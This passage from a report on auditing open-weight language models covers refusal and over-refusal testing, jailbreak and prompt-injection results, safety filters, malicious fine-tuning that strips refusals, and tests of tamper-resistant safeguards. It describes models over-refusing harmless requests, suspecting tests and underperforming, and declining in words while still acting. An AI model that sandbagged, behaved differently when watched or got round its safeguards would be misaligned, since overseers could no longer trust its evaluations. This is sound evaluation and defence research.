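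Frequent refusals do not guarantee safe answers either. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on 9,415 Chinese-language cases each. Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 11.9%, yet Kimi gave unsafe answers more often (28.4% against 23.6%). Kimi was apparently refusing many of the wrong requests. A model can also fail a harmless user without refusing. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that the drawbacks of safety training varied between languages, and that on two of three test sets explicit refusals did not account for a substantial part of them. Graders should therefore judge both whether the model answers look-alikes and whether its answers are useful.

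Results depend heavily on how the request is presented. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes scores for the ordinary gpt-oss models, shown as failure rates in the table below.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| The same category, with known jailbreaks | 2.1% | 4.0% |
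| The same category, in harder and mostly longer conversations | 30.8% | 34.4% |
| User tries to override the system prompt | 22.0% | 36.1% |

An auditor who ran only the first test would have given the larger model a perfect score. OpenAI says its recent models do so well on the standard set that the set no longer gives a useful signal. The 30.8% on the longer conversations shows that the standard result is a poor guide to harder cases. It does not estimate how often the model fails ordinary users, because these conversations, though closer to real use, are deliberately difficult. To show how results vary with the type of request, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a template in which developers report refusals separately for direct requests, paraphrases, fictional framings and gradual escalation.

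Testers can script a long conversation in advance or adapt it to the model's replies. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) used a script, sending 13 open-weight models the same four user messages in each conversation regardless of their replies. This makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat. But a persistent user would respond to what the model wrote, and an adaptive tester (a person or another model) will probably find more failures. An audit could reasonably use scripts to measure its main failure rates and adaptive testers to look for problems that the scripts miss.

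Testing in other languages takes more than translating the English prompts, because the wording of an attack can change its success rate even within one language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built more than 200,000 prompts per model from templates in 60 languages. For six of seven models, paraphrased templates succeeded less often overall than the originals, so an auditor who used only the paraphrases would have reported those models as safer. Auditors should report each language's rate separately, because an average can hide a language in which refusals barely work.

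A model that controls a browser or a file system can do harm without writing anything objectionable. The developers of the K2-Horizon models tested them on 311 tasks in isolated environments, alongside GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that some tasks were openly malicious requests, while others used indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. The tests also included harmless tasks, to catch models that avoid harm only by failing to do their job. Running all the models inside the same agent software isolates the differences between them, but the results may not hold for a deployer who uses different software. Graders of such tests need to check what the model did, because it may decline in words and then carry out the action anyway.

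Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise. In a test of robot control, *SayDo* (2026) found signs that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test in 39% of cases and Kimi K3 in 13%. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a misleadingly low failure rate. The auditor can report how often a model shows suspicion and whether it fails less often when it does, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

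### Testing companion filters

A companion filter is a separate model that labels requests or answers as acceptable or not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also has open weights, reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. Mistral's Shieldstral also takes a policy from its user, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has one built in, according to *Iris Content Guard* (2026). Some filters also have adjustable settings. With Shieldstral, a deployer can choose how high a score must be before the filter flags a text, and the experiments in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used its default of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Readers can therefore learn little about a filter's performance from its name unless the audit also gives the policy and settings.

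OpenAI's main internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard applied several policies to each text at once and counted a result as correct only if the filter got every policy right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. This strict scoring makes the figures sound worse than they are. The figures also do not show whether the filter's mistakes let harmful texts through or blocked innocent ones.

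OpenAI's other scores have a similar problem. On an older public set of moderation examples, both versions achieved an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines two quantities, the share of harmful texts that the filter catches (recall) and the share of its flags that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor should report the share of harmful texts a filter misses separately from the share of its flags that are wrong, because an F1 score combines the two. A filter that catches 95% of harmful texts, with 74% of its flags correct, has an F1 of about 83%. Swapping those two percentages gives the same F1, but the filter then misses about five times as many harmful texts.

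Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when harmful messages are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful messages while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it will catch 90 harmful ones, miss 10, and block 1,998 harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags are mistakes. A deployer with impatient customers may well switch such a filter off.

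The model and filter also need testing together, because their separate failure rates don't determine how many harmful requests get through both. If the model answers 5% of harmful requests, the filter misses 10% of harmful texts, and the two fail independently, 0.5% of requests get through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. If the filter misses half of the requests that got past the model, 2.5% get through, five times as many.

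OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the filter, and that the filter is slow and expensive to run on everything. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal tool checks, and sometimes runs that tool in the background so that users do not have to wait. A deployer who runs the filter in the background too may let a harmful answer reach the user before the filter has finished, so the auditor should test the timing. OpenAI's multilingual test does not show how well the filter works in other languages, because it measured general knowledge in a chat setting.

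### Error rates and graders

The main results are the share of harmful requests the model answered, the share of harmless requests resembling them that it refused, and the filter's rates of misses and false alarms. The audit should report each result with the number of prompts tested, a margin of error that accounts for near-duplicate prompts, and a breakdown by language and type of harm.

These rates depend on the grader's accuracy. Most large tests use another AI model to judge the answers, and these judges make mistakes. In one of Kaya's tests, the AI judge counted 21.1% of Qwen2.5 3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labeling. Much of the disagreement was over replies that hit the length limit just as the model began to comply. The human labelers counted these as harmful, but the AI judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if the harmful content appeared in it.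 An auditor can avoid some of this disagreement by allowing longer replies and defining in advance what counts as harmful.

A sample of human labels can correct the rest. Suppose the judge flags 2% of replies and human reviewers agree with 90% of those flags. The reviewers also find that 1% of a random sample of unflagged replies are harmful. The corrected rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%. Most of the correction comes from the unflagged replies, which auditors may be tempted to skip because there are so many.

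Verdicts on individual prompts are unstable too. When Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates barely moved. A single changed verdict is therefore poor evidence that two versions differ. Comparing their overall rates on the same prompts is better.

### Who a good result protects

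A low failure rate on these tests suggests that the safeguards will usually work for people who don't modify the model. It will probably refuse a student who stumbles onto a dangerous subject, or someone who types a harmful request on impulse and gives up when it fails. A company that builds a product on the released version, with the recommended settings and filter, can use the results as a reasonable starting point for its own tests.

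Even a high score is not evidence of protection against people who modify the weights or run the model without the filter, because the tests didn't cover the version they use. The protection against unskilled users also ends once they can download a modified copy with the refusals removed.

### Repeating the tests

A large advantage of public weights is that anyone with suitable hardware can check an auditor's figures, even years later, by running the same tests on the same files. Providers of closed models change and retire them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between versions three months apart. During the work for *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, the provider withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4,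 so the researchers could report only the results they already had.

The same model files do not guarantee the same answers. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, keep a copy if they can, and report their hardware and software. With everything fixed, a model can repeat its replies exactly. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models, using the same software and no randomness in the choice of words, and every reply matched the original.

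Even when a model's weights are open, relying on a closed model to grade its answers can make a test impossible to repeat exactly. K2-Horizon's developers used GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, to judge the chat tests, and nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly once OpenAI retires it. An auditor can reduce the problem by using an open-weight judge, or by keeping the tested model's replies so that others can grade them again.

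If auditors publish everything, however, a developer can train its next model to pass the test prompts without fixing the underlying flaw, as Casper and colleagues warned in 2024. Auditors could instead publish some of the prompts and a hash of the file containing the rest. If they later show that file to another auditor, that auditor can use the hash to confirm that it has not changed.

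## Measuring dangerous capability after safeguards are removed

The central test of an open-weight audit examines what a skilled person could turn the model into, whereas refusal tests describe the version most people run. Testers remove the model's refusals, usually train it further in a dangerous subject, and then measure how well it performs.

### Why testers remove the refusals first

Most capability tests score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model scored zero on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. A copy that the researchers had trained to comply,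 with extra training in biology, scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

Refusals matter more in tests of a closed model, because its customers cannot simply train them away. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused. The same result for an open-weight model would not show what it can do once its refusals are removed, which is partly why the UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access.

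### The procedure in outline

The testers start by making a copy of the model that does not refuse, either through further training (fine-tuning) or by editing the weights directly. They then have to check that the copy still works well. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, an AI grader typically rated the fine-tuned Llama 3 models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers. Direct editing hardly affected quality. Multiple-choice scores did not clearly show the damage, so testers who rely on them may not notice that they have weakened the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a newer toolkit for comparing tampering methods, therefore measures general ability as well as harmfulness after each attack.

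Removing refusals exposes what the model already knows, but an attacker may also teach it new skills. The testers therefore train the copy in the risk domain, within a stated budget. They need to keep the final test questions out of this training and, if the model can browse the web, block sites that publish the answers.

Next, the testers run the same capability tests on the original model and the modified copy, with the tools a real attacker would have, and count refusals separately from failures. They can compare the copy's score with the original's to measure the safety gap, with the score of human experts or some other danger threshold, and with the scores of other available models to help judge marginal risk. The copy is a hazard, so they must guard it as carefully as any dangerous material. OpenAI, for example, did not release the copies it made.

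### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They also assumed the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of the assumed range could pay for a run of that size, but not for the research and failed experiments that usually come before one.

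The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on such requests close to 0% and preserved its scores on general science questions. The researchers then trained separate copies for biology and for hacking, using OpenAI's most effective in-house methods. They worked from a near-final checkpoint rather than the released version, so the paper's figures differ slightly from those in the model card.

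#### The biology arm

The researchers trained the biology copy to use a web browser in its work. Its training data combined public biology question sets, OpenAI's own specialist material, and laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for the copy to find. The researchers added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model being tested was furthest behind experts at finding such errors.

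| Test | What the model has to do | Expert mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write accurate answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
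| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% | Below |

The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests, though the model card shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

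The fine-tuned copy was generally more capable than the other open-weight models. But on most tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from those models.

#### The cybersecurity arm

For hacking, the researchers trained a copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. Training raised the score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the copy scored three points below o3. The researchers also tested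 the models on five simulated computer networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help.

The biology copy had gained mostly from losing its refusals and learning to browse, and neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests. Even after training with a browser, the hacking copy did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers tried other ways to improve the model's performance, including training it on another model's successful solutions, but none added more than four points.

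An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula for the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. If p is 20%, an attacker would need seven attempts to reach a 75% chance of success when α is 1, and 39 when α is 0.5. The researchers estimated from the model's actual results that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine may be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before the last one. The stated budget should therefore include the number of attempts.

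#### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

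The biology conclusion rests largely on the fine-tuned model doing no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The comparison with o3 is reasonably well supported, although some margins of error span several points. o3's placement below High depends on a threshold that OpenAI has not published.

### The outside review

Before release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while the table in METR's own account of the review (METR, 2025) shows eight.

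The review improved the tests. METR asked for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors. METR also asked OpenAI to separate refusals from real failures and to check ProtocolQA itself further. An earlier version of that test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on all the models.

METR made its recommendations without testing gpt-oss. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a different model, o4-mini. The recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change. It did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release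 the weights. METR reviewed a method, which falls well short of an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert mark on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A great deal therefore depended on ProtocolQA. The reviewers recommended dropping it from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that its decisions are holistic and that it has internal thresholds for biology, set in advance, but it did not share them. An outsider can therefore check that the fine-tuned model fell short of experts on certain tests, but not that it fell short of High. To check that, an auditor would need to see the threshold and evidence that OpenAI had fixed it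 before the results came in.

Even with these gaps, the study goes further than most developers' published work. Paskov and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, argue for "proportional evaluation", in which tests account for the risks specific to open weights instead of following practices designed for closed models. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four of their criteria. Che and colleagues observe that Meta's reports on its pre-release testing of two earlier models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, do not mention tampering. A developer may run such tests privately, but an auditor cannot credit results that nobody outside the company can see.

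### Measuring the safety gap

OpenAI's study took specialist data and a large budget. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers a cheaper measurement that outsiders can run on many models. Its central quantity is effective dangerous capability, a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The ideal test would consist of realistic dangerous questions with answers written by experts, but publishing it would be a hazard in itself. The toolkit therefore measures willingness and knowledge separately and multiplies them:

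effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

Compliance is the share of 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless knowledge. To keep refusals from affecting accuracy, the toolkit scores whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, not the answer it writes.

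The following example uses invented figures for two models from the same family.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with or without safeguards | 50% | 80% |
| Compliance with safeguards | 4% | 2% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 90% | 90% |
| Effective dangerous capability with safeguards | 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 |
| Effective dangerous capability without safeguards | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.450 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.720 |
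| Safety gap | 0.430 | 0.704 |

The large model looks slightly safer than the small one when its safeguards are in place, because it refuses more reliably, but it is much more dangerous once the refusals are removed.

The toolkit's developers tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while modified copies complied with up to 95%. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model was an exception and complied much more often than the other originals. Effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most of the originals but rose with size in the modified copies,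 so the gap between originals and modified copies widened with size in both families.

The product probably understates how much dangerous knowledge grows with model size, because it doesn't correct for guessing. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so a fully compliant model that knows nothing would score 0.25. After a standard correction, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, the Llama family's accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, whereas the raw score rises by only about half. But a model may be worse at answering real dangerous questions than the harmless substitutes, in which case the product would overstate the danger. The evidence also covers only two model families, both with fairly ordinary refusal training. The largest Llama model was too big for the toolkit's own removal methods, so the developers fine-tuned a compressed copy separately.

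A small gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards can be a bad sign, because a model with no working safeguards has no gap. SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it set, as The Next Web reported, so removing refusals could not raise the model's scores on those tasks. The same was true of gpt-oss on OpenAI's hacking tests. An auditor should therefore report both the capability without safeguards, which is what an attacker can get, and the gap, which is how far the original model's scores understate that capability.

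### What tampering tests predict about other attacks

Tampering tests may also help auditors anticipate prompt attacks not yet invented. Che and colleagues tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each trained to forget hazardous biology. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The tampering also took less compute than the leading prompt attacks.

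For a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This result is weaker than the one from the easier test, but it is more useful to an auditor, who has to consider attacks that do not yet exist.

A tampering attack can be more successful than prompt attacks without predicting which models resist prompts well. Fine-tuning, for example, might recover the knowledge from every model. Milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, was a better predictor, because models that resisted it also tended to resist prompts. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include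 tampering. The improvement was modest, and all the models came from the same original.

Fine-tuning also did no better than prompt attacks on the original Llama model, which had not been trained to forget. The model scored 70% on the biology questions without an attack, 75% with the best prompt attack and 71% with the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning had little effect because there was no suppressed knowledge to recover. An auditor should run both prompt attacks and fine-tuning, and use the highest score.

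### In what sense the estimate is conservative

People often call the results of tampering tests conservative, meaning that they err towards overstating the danger. Whether they do depends on the attack in question. Let P be the best result that known prompt attacks get from the released version, let F be the best result from the testers' fine-tuning, and let W(B) again be the true worst case for an attacker with budget B. Then, apart from measurement error,

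P ≤ F in most of the cases that Che and colleagues tested

F ≤ W(B) whenever the testers spent no more than B

The first line comes from observing one family of models, and it might not hold for a new model or a cleverer prompt. F is therefore usually a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but only a lower bound for tampering.

The gpt-oss study was cautious in two other ways. Few attackers have training methods as good as OpenAI's, so the result probably exceeds what a typical attacker would manage. The comparison with rival open-weight models also tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss added, because only gpt-oss was maliciously fine-tuned. The result is still not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. The OpenAI model card describes its biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities" and warns that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, but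 strictly speaking both sets of scores are lower bounds.

### What the tests can miss

Testers may not bring out everything the model can do. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set contained plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. To check how well a procedure finds hidden abilities, an auditor can try it on a "password-locked" model, one built by researchers to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

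Outside auditors will often have less money than the attacker they are imitating. The estimated total cost of an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels is under $1 million, which would not cover OpenAI's seven-figure computing budget. Such an auditor could inspect the developer's own fine-tuning runs and repeat a sample of them, or do smaller runs and claim only what those support. Inspecting the developer's runs probably gives better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do, provided the auditor can see the training data, the failed attempts and the final weights.

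Attackers can also benefit from training that others have paid for. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. Someone with little money could start from that improved copy and only have to remove any remaining refusals. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of METR's review. It seems quite likely to happen with an open-weight model, so auditors who leave it out should say so.

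A model's capability can rise after the audit even if nobody changes its weights. Much of the biology copy's improvement came from using a browser, and a better search tool could raise its score again. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which hacking systems did better when they divided the work among several agents. An auditor should therefore list the tools used and repeat the tests when much better ones appear.

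The conclusions about gpt-oss apply only to that model. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was well below the High level for hacking. In 2026, SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Wallace and colleagues also warned that small capability gains over a series of releases could eventually carry open-weight models past a dangerous level. This is a good reason to test each new model against a fixed threshold as well as against its rivals.

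Most of the tests measure a step towards harm instead of the harm itself. Finding an error in a written protocol is easier to test than guiding a novice through laboratory work, and a simulated network is simpler than a real company's. A high score may overstate the danger if the untested steps are the hard ones, and a low score may understate it if an attacker can get help with the tested step elsewhere.

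A model may also recognise a test and perform below its ability, whether or not it still refuses requests. If the testers have correct answers, they can sometimes overcome this by fine-tuning the model to produce them, and a model that was holding back may improve unusually fast. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it can strengthen only the successes that the model produces, so it cannot help if the model never makes a serious attempt. Auditors can look for large jumps in score after very little training, or for an ability that appears in ordinary use but disappears under test. Either is a reason to keep testing, though a model that underperforms consistently might show neither.

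## Measuring how hard safeguards are to remove

If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the case for releasing it depends partly on how much work it takes to remove them. Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, so researchers have tried two ways to build stronger safeguards into the weights. They can train the finished model further so that later changes do not easily restore the harmful behaviour, or they can filter the original training data so that the model learns less harmful material in the first place. The evidence for filtering is better, though it comes mostly from small models and from one subject, biology.

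### Training a finished model to resist change

The best-known attempt at the first approach is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from 2024 that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted developers to be able to release a model without attackers recovering its knowledge of, say, biological weapons. They assumed an attacker who has the weights but limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small adjustment to the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

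TAR starts with a model in which another method has already suppressed the hazardous knowledge. In each round of training, the software simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much the attack achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

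attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The two λ values set the weight of each term. Without the second term, a developer could minimise the first by filling the model with noise.

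The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead trained the model so that, after an attack, it would be as uncertain as possible about the next word. In their simulations, the model eventually stayed uncertain throughout the attack.

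The TAR paper reported that an unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 70.5% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. With TAR, the model scored 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it averaged 35.2% after up to 26 different attacks. The best of four rival methods averaged 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR also reduced the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

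### How small changes to the test altered the verdict

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and another defence, Representation Noising (RepNoise). RepNoise is meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful requests into random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested the developers' published protected models, using only the kinds of attack that the defences were designed to withstand.

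| Change to the test | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack five times, with the examples in random order | RepNoise | The defence held | At two of three settings, the worst run was about as harmful as an unprotected model |
| The same | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third partly succeeded | The worst run of each attack brought accuracy above 60% |
| Use a standard training program | Both | Mixed results with the developers' own programs | Attacks generally succeeded more consistently |
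| Adjust the attack's training schedule | TAR | The attack sometimes failed | The attack succeeded reliably |
| Use the model's chat format and read its full answers | TAR, first version | About 25%, the same as guessing | Above 45%, with no fine-tuning |

The first change matters because an attacker can try again and needs only one success. RepNoise's original test program presented the examples in the same order every time, so repeating the test would have given the same result. If an attack succeeds one time in five, someone who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5).

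Qi and colleagues thought of adjusting the training schedule after studying how TAR worked. In the attacks that failed, training had become unstable in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model. An attack that avoided this instability recovered most of the lost knowledge with almost no extra computation. An auditor should therefore design some attacks for the defence being tested, because a standard set may miss its weak point.

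The defences also seemed to hide knowledge without removing it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text that should not have taught it anything hazardous, its score on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered, so the weights must still have contained that knowledge. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Auditors can use the same test, which takes little compute, whenever a developer says that a model has "unlearned" something. The test may also show whether ordinary customisation would accidentally weaken the safeguard.

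Qi and colleagues found side effects that the original tests had missed, and that an auditor who tested only hazardous biology would also have missed. An updated model from TAR's developers no longer revealed its knowledge when the prompt format changed, but it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also complied with 32.2% of one set of general harmful requests, up from 22.2%.

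Averages can also hide a failure. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology data. Only two used a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, although Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that this method largely defeated TAR. As an invented example, suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at 26% and two raise it to 65%. The average is still below 29%, but a real attacker would choose one of the two that worked.

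Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used to train the defence. Auditors should check for such overlap before relying on a developer's results. They should also repeat each attack with different random seeds, use well-tested attack software, and report the worst result.

Anyone who claims that a safeguard is durable also needs to state which attacks the claim covers. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A "TL-15" rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

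Such defences have performed poorly in independent tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but independent testers have undone even the leading ones within several hundred training steps. Methods that resist removal longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. AISI said in its 2025 post that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to undo current methods. An auditor should therefore put little weight on a developer's own durability figure until someone else has tried to break the defence.

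### Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered, and then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed.

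The filter had two stages, designed to keep the cost down:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled texts, judged the remaining documents and rejected those that scored above a set threshold.

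The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and rejected every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, they used the classifier only for the last phase of training, to keep more harmless science.

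The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text of this kind for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences O'Brien and colleagues added after training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring out hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. They therefore passed the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed, which suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

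O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge outside biology. However, the filters also discarded a good deal of harmless text, and the researchers warn that this could have effects that standard tests do not detect.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct a weakness in the usual biology test, WMDP's biology section. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, far above chance, so an auditor might mistake better test-taking for recovered knowledge. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that did not show the options together.

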